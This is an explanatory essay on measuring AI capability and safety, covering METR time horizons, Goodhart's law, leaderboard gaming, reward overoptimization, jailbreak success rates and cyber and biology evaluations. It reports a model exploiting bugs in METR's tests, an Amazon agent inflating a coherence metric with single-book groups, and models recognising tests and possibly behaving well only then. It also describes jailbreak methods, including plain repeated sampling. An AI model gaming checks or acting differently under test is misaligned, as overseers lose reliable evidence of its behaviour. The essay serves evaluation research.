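A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster when they succeed. METR wants tasks whose later steps depend on what happened earlier, so a model that solves a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't have a thousand-hour horizon.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In its January note, METR reports that they are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. By that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes at operating a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving, and reported similar exponential trends at very different levels. The trends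 are good evidence that progress is not confined to software, but the differences in level mean that no single length of time describes how autonomous a model is.

The time horizon is also a weaker guide to software work outside the suite. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they had improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. In later work, METR found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of by automatic tests. These are problems of construct validity, since the name "time horizon" suggests human work in general.

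The people METR timed also knew little about the projects beforehand. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than we would expect from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio between contractors and maintainers applied generally, a task that METR rates at ten hours would take someone who knows the project well about half an hour to two hours.

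Even an accurate horizon wouldn't show how much work a company could hand over to a model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task, and an employee has to do the work from scratch whenever it fails. If checking the model's result takes half an hour, the employee spends three hours on average and saves two. If checking takes three hours, the employee spends five and a half hours on average and loses half an hour by using the model. METR similarly says in its January note that estimating a speedup requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

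### Evidence from work inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for tasks that their own staff had given to AI in real research projects. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from these rates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

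Naam's comparison predicts these models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch index instead of using METR's own measurements, so part of the gap could come from the prediction. Another part comes from the difference between outsiders and experts, which Naam acknowledges may be as much as tenfold. Dividing both gaps by ten leaves factors of about three and four, which messier work could plausibly explain. The figures therefore don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but they are strong evidence against reading the chart as a description of everyday research.

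Naam's finding about growth may be more damaging. If real-world horizons were always 30 times shorter than METR's, they would still reach any given length, about five doublings later. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, so the gap widened. This directly challenges METR's best defence, which has been that growth rates are reliable even when levels are not. However, the evidence covers only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks that researchers hand to AI could have changed in that time.

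### The November 2026 update

METR's 20 November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the news reports do not establish how many of the new long tasks METR timed people doing.

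The open-ended tasks gave very different results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them. Companies can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, but it is much harder to train them this way to choose a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

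METR no longer relies on the horizon alone when the stakes are high. Its staff examined confidential evidence from inside the company for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check the published horizons more easily than that assessment.

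## What happens when a measure becomes a target

A measure that worked well can stop working once people aim for it. An AI company attracts attention and customers when its models have a long time horizon, so it has a reason to train them for the kinds of tasks METR uses. This is different from choosing a bad measure in the first place. The wartime count of aircraft shot down by merchant ships' guns, for example, was misleading even without manipulation.

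Around 1970, in a school experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. With ordinary teaching, the same test might have been a reasonable guide to what the children knew.

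An evaluator can ask whether a measure tracked the objective before anyone had a reason to raise the score. If it didn't, the evaluator needs a different measure. Otherwise, hiding the questions or making less money depend on the score may be enough to keep the measure useful.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular version

The British economist Charles Goodhart describes the origin of his law in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to add up cash and bank deposits, and each country tended to target the total that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the totals that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical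 regularity will tend to collapse" once authorities put pressure on it for control purposes.

He calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, and his evidence has other possible explanations. The oil shock and rising inflation disturbed economies in the same years. Choosing the total with the most stable record also selects partly for luck, so some disappointment was likely even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real relationships that depend on the institutions of the time, not chance patterns. For example, if a central bank limits one type of deposit, commercial banks can offer customers another type that does the same job.

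According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart. Campbell claimed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found examples of both in American police departments, which were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording some complaints. They could also help a burglar get a lighter sentence if he confessed to unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he hadn't committed.

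The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits Keith Hoskin with the modern formulation in 1996. This version is stronger than Goodhart's own claim, since he said only that regularities tend to collapse, but it doesn't specify how bad the result will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

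### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways optimizing a measure can break its link with a goal. They call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and note that these ways often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a model's score M is its true quality Q plus independent noise N, where Q and N are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. (A quality of zero means an average model.) If a model scores m, then Q and N must add up to m. Since they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of m on average, so the model's expected quality is m/2. For unequal variances the formula is:

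E[Q | M = m] = m × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N))

A buyer who tests many models and picks one that scored 20 points above average should therefore expect it to be only 10 points better than average. If a longer test cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter of the variance in quality, the expected advantage rises to 16 points. The buyer is still right to pick the top scorer, because expected quality rises with the score.

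For this reason, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that regressional Goodhart is ordinary error and not what the law is about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since a buyer who knows the variances can correct the estimate. The noise exists before anyone aims for a high score, but it averages out to zero across all the models and becomes a bias only when someone selects the top scorer.

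The halving result also depends on the noise being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose one model in 1,000 finds a bug in the test that adds 100 points, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests. In a large enough group, the models with the highest scores will be those that found the bug. If finding it has nothing to do with quality, those models will be about average, and choosing the top scorer will be little better than choosing at random. If models that exploit bugs are also worse at honest work, it will be worse than choosing at random.

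Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure outside the range where people have checked it. Human graders may prefer longer answers because, among ordinary answers, the longer ones contain more information. A developer who keeps selecting for length will eventually get padding. Gao and colleagues report that models produced very long answers where short ones would have been better.

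Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score in a way that doesn't improve the skill it is meant to measure. If a model's developer ignored a benchmark, a high score is evidence of skill, because skill produced the correct answers. Training the model on leaked answers raises the score without improving the skill. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes pupils' grades. A developer may train on leaked answers by accident, by collecting training data from web pages that contain the test.

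Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. Suppose the insurance company announces that it will buy whichever model does best on its test claims. A supplier who wants the sale can then tune a model to the format of those claims, try many versions, or obtain the claims in advance. Lenders face similar behaviour when they use machine learning to decide who gets credit. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023) finds, in a theoretical model of such decisions, that averaging several predictive models reduces the cost of manipulation.

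### Rewarding one task out of two

People can also damage a measure's usefulness without cheating, by spending more time on what it counts. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991. In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort e₁ into a task that the employer can measure and e₂ into one that it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus b for each unit of measured output. The worker chooses the two efforts to maximize:

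b·e₁ + a(e₁ + e₂) − ½e₁² − ½e₂² − k·e₁e₂

Here a is how much the worker cares about doing the job anyway, the squared terms are the cost of effort, and k is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. Setting the derivatives to zero gives:

e₁ = a/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

e₂ = a/(1 + k) − kb/(1 − k²)

If k is between 0 and 1, a higher reward increases effort on the measured task and reduces effort on the other. The table uses a = 15 and k = 0.5.

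| Reward b | Measured effort e₁ | Unmeasured effort e₂ | Value if it is e₁ × e₂ | Value if it is the smaller effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 112 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 108 | 6 |
| 9 | 22 | 4 | 88 | 4 |

Measured output rises in every row. When the value of the work is the product of the two efforts, a small reward helps the employer but a large one hurts. When the more neglected task limits the whole result, any reward hurts. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the worker finds the two tasks interchangeable and the unmeasured one is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

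The sign of k matters as much as the size of the reward. If practice at one task makes the other easier, k is negative and rewarding the measured task increases effort on both. An AI company that pays its engineers for benchmark accuracy would want to know whether work on accuracy also makes its AI models more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, as the model predicts if the two compete for engineers' time. But reliability may also be harder to improve.

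### The body count in Vietnam

Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese militaries published estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify and few believed. Robert McNamara's Defense Department wanted more cautious figures, so the army began to count only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. This was arguably a better way to describe past fighting. An honest count would usually be too low, because the enemy carried away many of its dead.

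Commanders then used the count to judge individual units, so officers needed bodies to report. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had held command in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said units often inflated the count. They were looking back on a lost war and may have wanted to blame the reporting system, but they were also criticizing figures from their own commands.

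Captured weapons provide a separate check on body counts. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters and captured only about 750 weapons, or one for every 15 bodies. Some fighters may have been unarmed, and comrades may have recovered other weapons. But an internal Army review later estimated that the operation had killed 5,000 to 7,000 civilians. If so, the division may have counted many real bodies but wrongly recorded civilians as enemy fighters. That matches Campbell's second claim, since the pressure for high counts gave soldiers a reason to be less careful about whom they killed.

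The body count was also a doubtful measure of success in the war as a whole. North Vietnam could replace many of its losses, and a battalion could report high counts without gaining control of any territory. More honest reporting would have corrected the counts but not solved this problem.

### Developers and a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score and rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests from between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of the company's experience with it.

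"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none. The highest of several noisy scores will tend to be too high even if all the versions are equally good, which is an example of regressional Goodhart.

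To show this, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error and so didn't really differ. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that level, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

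The likely size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of roughly 100 points from ten versions in one place and roughly 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking toward zero as users cast new votes on the released model. That is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by chance, but if the versions really differ, the best one keeps its advantage.

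Arena considers this a good thing, since developers find out which version people prefer. Whether it is good depends on how well votes on the site reflect what users need. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good to them. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that Meta may have entered a slightly different version from the public one, "optimized for conversationality". If a version wins votes by being chatty, collecting more votes may not correct its high score.

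Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data raises scores. They trained a small model on three mixtures of data and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site. They used MMLU exam questions to check its general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
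|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard isn't the live leaderboard and uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues relied on ArenaHard because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's. But that correlation could come from models that weren't trained on Arena data, and it might be weaker for a model that was. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on similar requests, but not how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard. It also isn't evidence of much harm, since the drop in the exam score was small and didn't grow steadily with the amount of Arena data.

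Live questions give a leaderboard only limited protection, because users repeat requests. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so companies that receive more requests can prepare better for the next month's. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and fully open-source models together about 9%. Arena disputed a similar figure and said that open models made up 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the researchers' figure rises to 38.6% if it includes the 29.7% that went to models with public weights but less open licences.

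Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit versions if there was capacity, and that Cohere had tested more unreleased models in 2025 than OpenAI or xAI. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the advantage from noise. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that Arena's first response didn't address the point he found most interesting, that companies could discard bad results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, which would also show readers how many attempts a company had needed.

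### Training against a proxy

During training, a computer can search for high scores far more thoroughly than a company's staff can. Many developers train chat models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training searches for answers that get high scores from it.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this search goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. In one method, called best-of-n, a model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed this formula:

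R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers improves the gold score by 0.83 and the best of 150 by 1.0, but the best of 60,000 improves it by only 0.66.

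The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, where the formula is R = d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. Under their assumptions, noise alone could have slowed the improvement but never reversed it, so they attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization continued, the answers became less and less like those the small reward model had been trained on.

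These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, which were considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The researchers warned that their formulas might fail for more capable systems. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the experiments couldn't detect cases where human judges prefer a bad answer.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Researchers still can't predict every part of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found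 no clear rule for how it changes with the amount of preference data.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can also undermine a measure by behaving differently when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test requests from ordinary ones. At the best layer of every model, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.7, which means that, given a random request of each type, it would correctly pick out the test request more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

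The result shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a request comes from a test, but not that this information affects their behavior. Part of the signal could also come from differences in style between the two sets of requests. Models' ability to detect tests seems likely to grow, since *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at it.

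Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for propensity tests than for most capability tests. A model that recognizes a safety test could behave well only during the test, whereas a model still has to solve the problems on a mathematics exam even if it recognizes the exam. This can happen without any developer intending it, because if training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

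### When targets still produce progress

The evidence suggests that a measure can stay useful after people start aiming for it, whereas the popular version of Goodhart's law implies that it becomes useless immediately. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score kept improving through a lot of proxy optimization before it began to fall. ImageNet was a target for years, and its ranking of model designs still held up on ImageNot.

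A recent case at Amazon includes both real progress and a spoiled measure. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments that AI agents ran on two book recommendation systems. The agents changed the training setup and kept changes that raised a chosen metric. For one system, the metric was how often six recommendations included the book a customer bought next. Engineers had reached 3.79% in four weeks, and the agents raised this 1.82-fold, to about 6.9%. The agents could see the program that computed the metric but couldn't change it, and the purchases it used weren't in the training data. Buying a recommended book is also close to what Amazon wants customers to do.

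The other system sorted books into groups and subgroups, and was scored on how similar the books in each group were. The agent found it could raise this score by creating more and smaller groups, until many of the deepest ones contained a single book. A single-book group is perfectly coherent but doesn't help a customer browse. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of group size. The final coherence score was 2.1 times the engineers' baseline, but no run met all three of the team's targets for coherence, genre and group size. The gain in predicted purchases is much better evidence of progress, because the agent had no similarly easy way to raise it.

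Published criticism can't show how often measures work well as targets. For example, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications selected because they explicitly discuss the limitations of benchmarks. A benchmark that guided useful work for years without trouble would be unlikely to appear in them.

Developers can optimize too far even for a useful target, and the target's own score won't show when that happens. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the gold model, while the proxy's score kept rising past it. A developer without a gold model needs a check that played no part in training or selection, such as new questions, human review of a sample of answers, or results from customers. If the developer starts choosing models by that check too, it becomes another target.

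## Measuring danger: rates, worst cases and cutoffs

People who use a model for ordinary work care most about how it does on average, while a government worried about serious harm is more interested in what it does very rarely. In the invented insurance example, model B makes one harmful error per 1,000 tasks, which the company can tolerate if each error costs a few hundred dollars. A model that helped one user in a million to black out a city would have a far lower failure rate but could do far more damage. Some harms are also deliberate. A criminal can keep rewording a request until the model complies, whereas ordinary customers don't reword a claim until the model gets it wrong.

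### Rare failures and repeated tries

If a model fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 63% for 1,000 tries and above 99% for 5,000.

Real failures often come in clusters. Suppose instead that the model works perfectly nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day a faulty update makes it fail on 1% of tries. The average failure rate is still 0.1%. With 1,000 tries a day, the chance of at least one failure on a given day falls from 63% to about 10%, but a bad day brings about ten failures. A company whose staff can repair two mistakes a day would much prefer independent failures.

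Failures can also cluster in particular requests. If a model always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others, a tester who repeats an ordinary request a million times will see no failures. Attackers look for the requests that make the model fail every time, so the average failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed. Because every customer uses a copy of the same model, a request that makes one copy fail can work on all of them.

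A model that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it passes n independent tests, the upper 95% confidence bound on that rate is about 3/n. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and about three million for a rate below one in a million. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its intended scope in 0% of cases, the strength of the result depended on the number of cases. Zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 10,000 with up to about 0.03%. These bounds assume that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

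A failure rate also gives all failures equal weight. If model A's five errors per 1,000 tasks cost $100 each and model B's single error costs $10,000, B does 20 times as much damage. The company can allow for this by multiplying the frequency of each type of error by its cost, provided it has seen enough errors to know those frequencies. Nobody has that information about a disaster that has never happened, so evaluators often look for the worst thing a determined person could get the model to do.

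### Comparing attack success rates

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. In one common form, jailbreaking, the attacker tries to get a model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. Researchers usually summarize the result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons between these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

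Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a sound comparison of two rates. The rates must be estimates of comparable quantities, and each estimate must be accurate. Comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one would fail the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found jailbreaking studies that make much the same mistake.

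In one study, researchers attacked Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The older method adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts it over 500 steps, after which the researchers sampled one answer. With their own method, they sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If a request had a 1% chance of working on each try, it would have about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't establish which method is better.

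Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of tries. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

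Both results are possible because the same average success rate can be spread differently across requests. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80. An attacker gets answers to 20% of them whether they try each request once or 49 times. If the model instead has a 20% chance of answering any request on each try, one try per request still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but 49 tries per request will almost certainly get answers to all 100.

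Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaking methods, and the best succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's 160 requests to the same model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different judges, but researchers who claim that a sophisticated attack works should at least show that it works better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

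Whether to count one try or many depends on how many tries an attacker can make. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests might care most about the first few tries. If people can download a model and run it themselves, nobody can limit their tries, and the rate after hundreds of tries is more relevant. A study that reports only one of these rates is of little use to people who need the other.

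The choice of requests can also make a rate misleading. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly allowed in two. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence of danger.

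Finally, someone has to decide whether each attack worked, and researchers often leave this to another AI model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Judges' mistakes can also differ between real models. One group of researchers noticed that its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

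Judge errors matter even more when harm is rare. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 1% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about one in twelve flagged answers will be a real success. Evaluators can correct most of this error by having people check the flagged answers.

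These problems affect comparisons between rates. If a red team wants to know only whether an attack is possible, one confirmed success is enough, however many tries it took.

### What ten runs can establish

UK AISI recorded such a success in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

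The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for results like these, assuming the runs are independent. For three completions in ten runs, the lower limit is the success rate at which three or more completions would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

| Runs completed | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
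| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 21% to 40% |

The intervals for three and six completions overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%. Long attack simulations are expensive, so evaluators may not be able to run that many.

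Other results also indicate that the newer version is better. It completed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the older version had never completed it. AISI also records how many steps a model finishes, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. The older version finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16.

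For a security agency, the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate may not matter much. An attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if the rate is 30% per try, and still a 30% chance if the true rate is 7%. The result is much better evidence that the model can complete this attack than it is of the model's success rate.

A hundred more runs would narrow the interval without making the simulation more realistic. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

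The simulation may also underestimate what a model can do. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as its budget approached that limit. AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens for another set of shorter cyber tasks, because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons. This lower limit is useful for tracking progress, since every model gets the same budget and the results still vary, but it is a poor choice for estimating the worst case because a well-funded attacker can pay for more tokens.

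### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Cyber tests can measure a model working alone, but to find out whether a model could help people make biological weapons, evaluators also need to measure uplift, the increase in people's performance due to the model. Models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but a good written answer may not help someone who has never handled cells.

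*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on this question. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading AI models without the companies' safety filters. Participants got no instruction beyond safety and AI training, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

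Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome, or primary endpoint. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did better on some other measures. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

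Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers decided after the trial to also fit a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. This post-hoc analysis estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

| Result | Success with AI relative to success without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
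| A typical task (post-hoc estimate) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The estimates lie on opposite sides of 1, which would mean no effect, but they don't contradict each other. Both intervals include a moderate benefit, no benefit and some harm. (They have the same upper limit by coincidence.)

Nobody could choose the primary endpoint to fit the results. It also measures the danger more directly, because making a virus requires completing every stage. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in the number of novices who finish, but it rests on only nine successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

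The post-hoc estimate uses much more of the data and supports a modest benefit on individual tasks. The statistical model gives about an 86% chance that AI helps at all on a typical task. However, researchers who choose an analysis after seeing disappointing results have more freedom to find a pattern, even if they choose carefully. Hong and colleagues seem to have done so by comparing several models. Success on separate tasks also doesn't mean someone could carry out a whole project. The participants never had to join the steps together, obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

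Neither result measures the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial for that. Some participants barely used the AI models, 40% of the group with AI access never uploaded a picture for advice, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined person with better prompting skills might gain more. The models also dated from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The trial is better evidence that high scores on written biology tests can exaggerate how much a model helps beginners.

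### Safety scores that rise with capability

Trials like this take months, so developers rely heavily on safety benchmarks that they can run in hours. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzes dozens of models and finds that scores on many of these benchmarks correlate highly with both general capability and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model and present this general improvement as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The paper proposes defining AI safety research by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability.

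A safety improvement is still real if it correlates with capability. If a more capable model misreads fewer insurance forms and so makes fewer harmful payments, customers are safer. Limiting safety research to goals separable from capability might help funders who want to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen, but a customer choosing between two finished models has no reason to care why one makes fewer mistakes.

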